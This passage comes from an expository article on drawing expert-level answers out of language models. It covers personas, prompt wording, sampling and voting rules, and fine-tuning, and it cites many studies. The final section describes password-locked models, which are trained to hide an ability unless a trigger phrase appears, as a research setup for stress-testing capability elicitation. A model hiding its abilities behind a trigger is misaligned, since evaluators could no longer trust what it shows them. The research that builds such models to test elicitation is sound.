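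The students without the hint therefore knew what they needed but didn't use it. The hint didn't specify which story mattered or how, so it is a fair analogy for a prompt like "What would a specialist say?" The groups were small, though, and the need for a hint depended on the setting. When another 17 students memorised only the general's story, 7 solved the puzzle without a hint.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried a vaguer hint on people who knew the science but also had a competing intuition. They had 100 undergraduates judge 480 statements about life and matter, such as "air occupies space", as true or false. Between statements, some students spent two seconds looking at a scientific image, such as a force diagram for statements about weight. Others saw everyday photographs, such as one of dumbbells, and a third group saw only a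 cross.

Students who saw the scientific images had 1.57 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who saw the cross, which would take someone from 80% correct to about 86%. The everyday photographs made no difference to accuracy, so Shtulman and Young think students were already using the everyday interpretation by default. But the scientific images helped about as much on statements where intuition and science agree, so they may just have made students more careful, although Shtulman and Young doubt it.

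In their second experiment, 138 students judged one set of statements, took the seven-minute tutorial mentioned earlier, on either life or matter, and then judged a new set. The tutorial explained the scientific principles, named the usual misconception and gave counterexamples, such as algae, which are alive but don't seem to move by themselves, and comets, which move but aren't alive. In the subject they had just studied, students' accuracy on the counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between these and the intuitive statements shrank from 10 points to 4. The gap didn't shrink in the other subject.

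The students had covered both subjects at school, so the tutorial was partly a reminder and partly a lesson. The experiment can't separate these effects or show how much naming the misconception contributed. In both experiments, correct judgements of counterintuitive statements still took about 0.12 seconds longer.

### "You are an expert"

The most popular prompt of this kind gives the model a role, or persona. For the wing it would be:

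> You are an aerodynamicist. Why does a wing produce lift?

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role to the prompt did not improve accuracy overall, and the effect of any particular role looked largely random. *Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues, is subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy". *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists that report among several that found personas had small, uneven and unpredictable effects on test scores.

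In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are small by today's standards. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly worked out that the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice is 35/36, but when it had the role of a maths expert, it counted nine rolls that total less than 3 instead of one.

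The same personas helped with some other work. On open-ended tasks marked out of 10, long expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology questions, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may push the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their remedy, PRISM, trains a model to use expert-role behaviour only on requests where the model's own comparison favoured it. Someone who can't train the model can get part of the benefit by leaving the role out of factual questions.

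Open questions may be a fairer test of a persona than multiple choice. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role. Another model scored the answers on five-point scales without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
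| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| General expert in the field | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Specific expert, selected for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 |

A more specific role made the answers deeper but less clear, and hardly changed their accuracy. The specific expert scored slightly higher on average than no role when someone wanted advice, for example about chest pain, but having no role worked best when someone wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. "Why does a wing produce lift?" also asks for an explanation.

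Ji and colleagues report larger gains in depth. They collected real requests in which users had given a model a role, wrote a version of each without the role, and ran both versions through eight models. A judging model assessed depth using a checklist for each task, which covered things like priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. With the role, depth rose by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen3.5 models, by 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4. It rose by only 1 point in Llama 3.3 and didn't change in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after they adjusted for length, and the judge agreed well with three human graders on depth.

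In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asked for code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The original prompt produced a generic answer. When the researchers added "as a data scientist", the reply included a warning that the standard treatment for sepsis, giving large amounts of fluid, can be dangerous for someone with a brain injury because the brain may swell. Exceptions like this separate an expert-level answer from a textbook one. However, this is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their result.

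Along with the gain, strict compliance with explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. The evidence on correctness is inconclusive because the direction of the effect changed when a different model judged the answers.

### Why expert tone is not expert content

A role changes what kind of writer the model imitates. Almost any expert role will produce technical vocabulary and a confident structure, because nearly everything specialists write has them. A role is much less likely to make the model mention the limits of the Kutta condition, which appear in only a small part of what aerodynamicists write. A real aerodynamicist may well give the textbook account too when a stranger asks a plain question, and the role doesn't specify how complete the answer should be.

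Two further findings fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had learned to reason from another model's worked solutions. Every persona raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's own subject. If a writing expert helps as much with physics as a physicist does, the extra text is probably doing the work. (In an ordinary chat model, the matching expert did usually beat a random one.)

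Ji and colleagues also read 321 replies in which the largest Qwen3.5 model gave unsupported details while playing a role. These were about 7% of its replies. Nearly a third of the problems were statistics, and a quarter were named people, organisations or similar. Such details make an answer read like a specialist's whether or not they are true. Personas didn't make unsupported details much more common, and the increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues accounted for the answers being longer.

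### Saying who is asking

A user can also describe the reader instead of the writer:

> I teach aerodynamics to final-year engineering students. Why does a wing produce lift?

Without the first sentence, the model can only guess the user's level from the question. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how consistent these guesses are. They gave GPT-4o questions from two exam collections and asked it to rate the asker's expertise on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They ran every question five times and measured agreement between the runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement. With a simple prompt, the scores were 41 for one collection and 31 for the other. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time for the first and 83% for the second.

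The questions came from exams, so there was no real user and no correct guess, and "unknown" was often the sensible reply. The low agreement shows that the guesses are unstable, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong about real people. Still, a question is poor evidence of expertise, since anyone can paste in a technical one. Cao and Huang built a system that asks users about their knowledge before it answers. Asking an average of 1.2 questions made its estimates nearly three times as accurate.

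People like answers that suit their level. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students use a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, the students rated their own expertise and compared an ordinary reply with one written for the level they reported. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary replies and 4.36 for the tailored ones. Park and colleagues could also estimate a student's level from the wording of a question and the student's typing rhythm. The estimates were off by an average of 0.4 steps on a five-step scale, but that accuracy relied on ten earlier examples from the same student.

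Just over half of the questions came from self-described novices, and only 45 came from experts, so the result mainly shows that beginners prefer answers written for beginners. It does not show whether those answers were more correct, since a beginner might give the equal-transit story the top rating. The studies covered earlier that put a biography of the user before factual questions found conflicting results on whether it affects accuracy.

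Describing the reader in the prompt is still worthwhile, because it gives the model one less reason to simplify. The prompt should not also include the user's own opinion about the answer, since a model may defer more to someone who appears to know the subject.

### Stating the task as a specialist would

A specialist would rarely ask why a wing produces lift. They would say what kind of wing, in what kind of flow, and which quantity they wanted to know:

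> What determines the circulation around a wing section with a slightly rounded back edge, in steady flow at a small angle to the wind?

To write this, someone must already know that circulation determines lift and that the shape of the edge matters. It is a good prompt for an aerodynamicist, but a test that used it would give the model half of the expert's judgement for free. A person who doesn't know the subject can ask for the same things in general terms:

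> Why does a wing produce lift? Give the explanation that specialists in aerodynamics would accept. State the conditions it depends on and the cases where it fails. Name the most common wrong explanation and explain what is wrong with it. Describe the disagreement if specialists disagree about an important point, but don't look for one if they don't.

This prompt states the standard the answer must meet, without giving the model a character to play. Only the question is about wings, so an examiner could use the same instructions for all 100 questions in a test. The request for the common error is based on Shtulman and Young's tutorial, which also told students what to reject. The prompt's last sentence is there because a model that has to list disputes may invent some.

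*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) provides the best large-scale evidence that precise questions help. Watson, Cho and colleagues analysed 369,837 questions from 13 collections. They generated six paraphrases of each question, had GPT-4o answer each one, and sorted the questions into three groups by how many of the six answers were wrong. They then looked for features of the original wording that were associated with being in a worse group. The table shows the odds of being in a worse group when a feature is present, relative to when it is absent.

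| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Excessive detail | 1.28 |
| Vocabulary specific to a field | 1.00 |
| A clear purpose | 0.85 |

Vague questions were linked to the most errors, while technical vocabulary made no difference on average. Asking like a specialist therefore probably helps because it makes the question more specific, and much less because it uses the specialist's words. Complicated sentences and unnecessary detail were also linked to more errors, which is a reason to put each condition in its own short sentence.

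These findings are correlations, since Watson and colleagues did not rewrite vague questions to see whether the answers improved. The link with vagueness did hold when they compared otherwise similar questions. Part of that link may come from the marking, because a vague question has several reasonable answers but the answer key usually has only one, so a model could lose marks for a sensible reading. A direct test would be to give a model the plain and rewritten versions of the same questions and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which version each came from.

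A precise question can also be leading. "Why does the longer upper surface make the air go faster?" is specific, but it assumes the equal-transit explanation. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured a milder version of this in medicine. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment either positively ("How effective is X for Y?") or negatively ("How ineffective is X for Y?"). The models had the same evidence either way, so their conclusions should have been the same.

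A positive and a negative question led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two runs of the same positive question. The wording therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points of disagreement, while asking again accounts for almost 24. Technical language didn't reduce the effect or make it significantly worse. The effect is small for a single question, but avoiding it takes no extra work. Both of the wing prompts above avoid it by asking what is true without suggesting an answer.

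### Showing worked examples

Experts often can't explain how they do what they do, so their method is hard to put into an instruction. A prompt can include examples of their work instead. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations between maths tutors and primary-school pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. GPT-4o had to work out from these how the experts thought and write it down as a list of steps. It then used the list to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations.

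For comparison, the model also used a three-step method that earlier researchers drew from interviews with four expert tutors, as well as a list it had written without seeing any conversations. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human it sounded, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores.

| Guidance for the model | Gain over no guidance |
|---|---|
| Its own list, written without examples | 0.43 |
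| The experts' stated method | 0.47 |
| Its own list from 320 conversations, limited to three steps | 0.62 |
| Its own list from 320 conversations, any length | 0.72 |

The examples helped most when the model could choose how many steps to write. But the model achieved more than half of the largest gain without any examples. Asking a model to describe how specialists approach a kind of problem, and then to follow that description, takes little effort and is worth trying before collecting expert conversations.

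The scores are a weak measure of expertise, however, because they barely separate experienced teachers from an unguided chatbot. The expert teachers' own replies scored only about 0.04 points above the model with no guidance, and 0.68 below the model's best condition. The separate scores for caring and usefulness also suggest that the scale mostly measures something other than expertise. Compared with the experts' stated method, the list drawn from conversations clearly improved caring (by 0.45 points), but its gain in usefulness (0.17) fell just short of statistical significance. The list had told the model to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. Examples can evidently convey how experts talk, but this study doesn't show how much of their subject knowledge they also convey.

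Gick and Holyoak's other experiments suggest that an example works best when its problem, as well as its solution, has the same structure as the new one. They told some students to use the story of the general's attack as a hint and gave others a story in which the general is organising a parade. In both stories, the general sends small groups down many roads, but only the attack resembles the doctor's problem. Of the students given the attack story, 76% found at least part of the solution, compared with 49% of those given the parade story and 8% of those given no story.

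A good example also narrows people's thinking. Students with the attack story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students without a story. Bad solutions can carry over too. In another experiment, students first tried to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 later suggested spreading the ray treatments over time, which would still damage the healthy tissue, compared with 3 of the other 21 students. Models may not respond to examples the same way, but the possibility that they do is a good reason to have a specialist check each example before it goes into a prompt.

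For the wing question, a suitable example would be a specialist's answer to why a spinning ball curves in flight. It could give the usual explanation and then add that a smooth ball can curve the opposite way at some speeds. Like the wing question, this one involves a familiar effect, a standard explanation and a condition that many people leave out. The answer doesn't mention the Kutta condition, so the model still has to supply it. A second example, on a question with no important exceptions, would show the model that it doesn't always have to find one.

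### Asking again

Most people ask a plain question, read the answer and ask another rather than write a careful prompt. In *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) examined whether people get better at prompting. It used Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points between users with the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for country, type of use and model.

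Experienced users were also more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and much less likely to hand it over in one instruction. The report doesn't test whether working in rounds caused their success. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left, so that only satisfied users were counted. Anthropic raises both problems. Controlling for task and country can't remove either, because two people with the same task can differ in skill and patience. Following the same people from their first week would help, and giving a random half of new users a lesson in prompting would help more.

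Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it would probably have counted one as a success if the user left happy with a textbook-level answer. The report is therefore modest evidence that experience helps people get what they want, and weaker evidence that it helps them get expert-level answers.

Gick and Holyoak ran a cleaner test of a late hint, although with very few people. Ten of the 17 students who had memorised only the general's story failed to solve the puzzle at first. When the experimenters then suggested using the story, six of the ten solved it, so a failed first attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

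Good follow-up questions ask the model to apply or limit its explanation:

> Does your explanation still work for a flat plate, for an aircraft flying upside down and for a wing with a rounded back edge?

> Which sentence in your answer would a specialist most want to qualify, and how?

The question about the three cases also serves as a check, because the equal-transit explanation can't account for lift from a flat plate. Writing it takes some knowledge, as does writing the specialist's version of the original question, but anyone can ask the other question.

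Follow-up questions can also make an answer worse. Yun and colleagues ran conversations in which a simulated patient kept pushing in one direction, first with a friend's experience and then with a request for agreement. Positive or negative wording had a larger effect in these conversations than in single questions. Ji and colleagues found that unsupported details build up. In the four Qwen3.5 models, the score for avoiding them, measured over the whole conversation so far, fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second replies and never fully recovered. If an early answer contains a doubtful claim, starting a new conversation with a better question is safer than building on it.

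### Choosing between prompts

An examiner who tries all five prompts on the same questions and reports only the best score will overstate the gain, because which prompt scores best is partly luck. A better method is to choose the prompt using half of the questions and report its score on the other half. The table gives the starting expectations.

| Prompt | Register | Detail | Accuracy | Strength of evidence |
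|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an expert" | More technical and less clear | Usually more, some of it unsupported | No gain or a loss on knowledge tests, and unclear for open questions | Fairly strong for tests, though mostly from older or smaller models; moderate for detail |
| Saying who is asking | Closer to the reader's level | Closer to the reader's level | No gain shown | Moderate for satisfaction, weak for accuracy |
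| Stating conditions, exceptions and the common error | Probably little change | More of the points an expert would include | Probably better than for a vague question | Weak to moderate: a large correlation and experiments on people |
| Worked expert examples | Closer to the experts' manner | Follows the pattern of the examples | Not yet shown | Moderate for manner, weak for knowledge |
| Neutral follow-up questions | Little change | More | Unknown, and leading questions make conclusions less consistent | Weak: experienced users differ in other ways too |

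## Longer thinking, repeated sampling and choosing among answers

Once the prompt is settled, a user can still apply more computation to a question. The model can think for longer, or it can answer several times and a person or a rule can choose among the answers. Both methods can help when the model can give the expert-level answer but is more likely to give the textbook-level one, though neither adds knowledge to the model.

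### How long to think

Turning thinking on often helps a lot, but lengthening it usually helps much less. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on questions from SimpleQA and FRAMES, which the models had to answer from memory. Most SimpleQA questions require a single fact. FRAMES questions require combining several, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

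| Model | SimpleQA, little or no thinking | SimpleQA, thinking | FRAMES, little or no thinking | FRAMES, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

Some of GPT-5's gain from thinking comes from answering more often. The prompt told it to answer only when sure, and without thinking it declined 75% of the FRAMES questions.

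After this first step, the gains mostly stopped. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much thinking at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES from low to medium effort and no more from medium to high. The Gemini 2.5 models kept improving for longer, but mainly because the smallest limits had cut off their thinking before it was finished.

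Longer thinking also led some models to give more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share for gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, it first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented details and wrote that it was "fairly sure". Two models made fewer errors when they thought for longer, but mostly because they declined more questions.

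Zhao and colleagues explain the ceiling with a result from information theory. For a question $c$ with correct answer $A$, let $\hat p$ be the trained model and $\hat R$ its final answer. Then

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model does, however long the thinking. But the inequality puts no limit on how much stored information an ordinary answer leaves unused, which is the part that matters for elicitation. When GPT-5 mini could search for documents, more thinking raised its accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking made no difference.

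All of these tests score short answers from 2025 models. Earlier sections described two results on questions closer to those experts face. Thinking corrected GPT-5.2's physics on the pendulum in free fall, and it helped GPT-5.6 Sol give more of the conflicting answers that published sources support. Thinking probably helps most when the expert-level answer requires combining facts or checking a condition, such as whether the Kutta condition applies to a rounded edge.

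### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose that whenever a model answers the question about the rounded edge, it has a 20% chance of giving an expert-level answer, a 60% chance of a textbook-level one and a 20% chance of the equal-transit story. These numbers are invented. The chance that $n$ independent attempts include at least one expert-level answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

which is 89% for ten attempts. Even an answer with a 2% chance turns up in 87% of batches of a hundred.

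The 20% has to be the chance of an expert-level answer to this particular question. A model that gives expert-level answers to 20 questions out of 100 may succeed on the same 20 every time, and then repeating the other 80 gains nothing. An examiner should therefore check how much the answers to each question vary before sampling more.

A user who doesn't know the subject now has to choose among ten answers, about two of which are expert-level. The usual rule is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. In this example, the textbook-level answer wins outright 86% of the time and the expert-level answer only 4%. Picking one of the ten at random would give the expert-level answer 20% of the time.

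Drawing more answers makes the vote worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the right answer has probability $p_1$ and some rival has a higher probability $p_k$, then with $N$ samples

$$\Pr(\text{vote picks the right answer}) \;\le\; e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.6, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is below 0.5% with 50 samples and at most about 1 in 45,000 with 100. If the right answer is the most likely one, then by the same theorem the vote becomes almost certain to pick it as the number of samples grows. Voting therefore makes a model give its most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right.

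### Why the answers come out alike

Ten attempts are less useful if they are all nearly the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ratings make this more likely, because people favour familiar text. They write the score that raters give an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a model with only pretraining gives it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward typical text for being typical. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. The more typical reply tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one pretrained model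 to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

In the standard theory, training on such scores produces a model $\pi^*$ with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ again controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Among answers that raters consider equally good, only the power $\gamma$ matters, and it favours whatever was already common. With $\gamma = 2$, chances of 20%, 60% and 20% become 9%, 82% and 9%. Ten attempts would then include an expert-level answer 61% of the time instead of 89%.

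This is better evidence about raters than the argument in the earlier section on why models simplify, because the paired replies were equally correct. It still doesn't show that raters prefer textbook-level answers, since typical text is often clearer, and clarity is a fair reason to call a reply helpful. Raters can also cancel the effect by giving the expert-level answer enough extra credit, which in this example means more than $\alpha \ln 3$. Training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

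Raising the temperature may not restore lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. In some cases the favourite's raw score was more than 14 above its rival's. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

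Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for several answers at once, with probabilities. For the wing, the prompt might be:

> Give five different answers to this question, with the probability of each: what determines the lift of a wing with a slightly rounded back edge?

A model's most likely single answer is the typical one, but its most likely list of five also includes less typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100 when asked to name a US state, and it named only two states in all. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, it named 20 states and said "California" five times. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the share of each question's correct answers that appeared in 100 responses rose from 10% to 67%, averaged over eight models. Asking for a list without probabilities reached 64%, so most of the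 gain came from asking for a list.

Accuracy changed much less. The next table shows the average results of nine models on 300 SimpleQA questions, with five responses to each.

| Prompt | Top answer correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Several answers with probabilities | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Both | 34.8% | 48.5% |

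Step-by-step reasoning accounts for most of the small gain. With every prompt, a correct answer was among the five but wasn't the top one on 12% to 14% of the questions. So the method mainly improves variety, and someone still has to recognise the right answer.

### Votes, confidence and graders

Voting does about as poorly on real factual questions as the arithmetic suggests. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested polling-based rules on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over 15 answers, o3-mini's accuracy didn't change. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 4 points on SimpleQA, the clearest improvement among the five models they tried. Voting also reduced wrong answers, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, but mostly because the model declined to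 answer more often. That is useful to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

Another rule is to trust the model's confidence. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a range of such rules, from choosing the single most confident sample to counting every sample equally, which is a majority vote. Rules in between give more weight to samples that rank higher in confidence. Confidence is hard to use for finding expert-level answers because a score based on token probabilities may be high simply when the wording is familiar. Asking the model to state its confidence is also a problem, since the model samples that number just as it samples the rest of its text.

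A separate grader can do better if it recognises expertise. Suppose 20% of the answers are expert-level, and the grader passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 53% of the answers that pass will be expert-level. But a grader that is biased towards the familiar account, and passes 30% of the expert-level answers and 60% of the rest, would cut the share from 20% to 11%. The section on judging answers covers how to tell which kind of grader one has.

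*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, on seven reasoning benchmarks. A single model acting as grader did worse than a majority vote on five of the benchmarks. Choosing the answer that different models agreed on beat the vote on all seven, by 0.5 to 20 points. But this method can't correct errors that the models share, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. If several models learned the same textbook simplification, their agreement on it is weak evidence that specialists would accept it.

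### The answer that is more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, designed a rule for crowds in which the people who know the answer are outnumbered. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in that state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Both sides were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence didn't change the result.

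People also predicted how others would vote. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result "no" got more votes than people predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer and the one the rule selects. In the wing example, with invented predictions, the rule works like this:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
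|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| Textbook level | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| Misconception | 20% | 15% | +5 |

The expert-level answer wins, although it has a third as many votes as the textbook-level one. The misconception also beats its prediction. This can happen whenever there are more than two options, so Prelec and colleagues' full rule uses the predictions of each group of voters separately. If $v_k$ is the share of votes for answer $k$, and $p(i \mid k)$ is the share that $k$'s supporters predict for answer $i$, the score of $k$ is

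$$V(k) = v_k \sum_i \frac{p(i \mid k)}{p(k \mid i)}$$

The predictions below average out to the 10%, 75% and 15% above.

| Supporters of | Predict expert level | Predict textbook level | Predict misconception | Score of their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level | 20% | 65% | 15% | 2.39 |
| Textbook level | 7% | 80% | 13% | 0.78 |
| Misconception | 9% | 70% | 21% | 1.40 |

An answer scores well if its supporters expect its rivals to be popular but the rivals' supporters don't expect it to be. That fits specialists, who usually know the popular account. It could also fit a fringe group that is wrong but knows it is in the minority. The proof that the rule works excludes this case by assuming that people reason ideally and that each answer's supporters think it more likely than anyone else does.

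With real people, the simple rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The questions about art prices come closest to the problem of the outnumbered expert. An average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a \$100,000 work above \$30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, a work needed about 25% of the votes, rather than 50%, to be judged "expensive".

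The results for language models are discouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) simulated four models with accuracies between 60% and 90%. On questions with two options, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time and a majority vote 85.1%. This isn't quite a test of the original rule, because the paper calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided, without asking any model what the others would say. The simulated models were also mostly right and erred independently, so there was rarely a misled majority to overrule.

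Ai and colleagues also looked at real exam questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was correct on 17.2% of them. Giving more weight to models with higher estimated accuracy raised this to 24.8%, about the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested the surprisingly popular rule and related methods on a panel of models. These methods reduced calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with a majority vote, making the panel's confidence a better guide to its accuracy, but they also lowered the accuracy itself. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to shared pretraining, which breaks the rule's assumption that voters have independent evidence. The problem is even worse for repeated samples from one model. They all come from the same weights, so they don't differ in knowledge as the voters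 in the Philadelphia example did, where only some knew about Harrisburg.

Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes a similar correction while a model is writing. It favours the next token $x$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

and ignores tokens that the strong model finds implausible. Suppose the strong model gives the expert's next word a probability of 0.2 and the textbook's 0.6, while a weaker model gives them 0.05 and 0.7. The ratios are 4 and 0.86, so the expert's word wins. The method can just as easily promote an error that the weaker model would rarely make. It also needs token probabilities from both models, which rules out many commercial chatbots, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

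### Using the differences between answers

Most of these rules require answers that are easy to count, such as letters or names. Explanations of lift rarely match word for word, so someone has to sort them into groups first. This sorting can hide the expert's contribution, because an answer that adds one condition to the usual account looks much like it.

Combining the answers avoids having to pick one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several candidate solutions and write a final one, so that a correct answer found in only a few of them has a chance of surviving. A simpler method is to paste the ten answers into a new conversation and ask for every claim that appears in only some of them. If two of the ten mention that the Kutta condition strictly needs a sharp edge, the list would include that point, which a vote would discard, and the user could look it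 up.

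## Fine-tuning a model to show what it knows

Unlike prompting and sampling, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can make the model default to an expert-level answer that it previously gave only rarely. But fine-tuning can also teach the model things it didn't know, so we can't tell from a higher score alone whether the model already had the knowledge.

A prompt works only if its wording brings out the right kind of answer, and phrases such as "You are an expert" often bring out little more than an expert's tone. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because nobody has to describe the answer they want. Training a model on demonstrations, each a question paired with a good answer, makes it more likely to give answers of that kind.

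Very few demonstrations can be enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with an arithmetic question. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, so a single example may be enough to show which kind of answer the trainer wants. In the same way, one specialist's answer about water in a pipe might show that physics questions call for conditions and exceptions. The model could then include them when answering a question about wings, if it knows them.

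### Abilities locked behind a password

To find out how much hidden ability a method recovers, researchers need models whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, which in this study was usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. They then tried to restore the strong answers without using the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

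On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of code. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics did as well in the other areas as models trained on demonstrations from every area. Transfer between MMLU subjects was usually good but less consistent. If explanations behave the same way, training a model on expert explanations of pipes and spinning balls could bring out expert explanations of wings.

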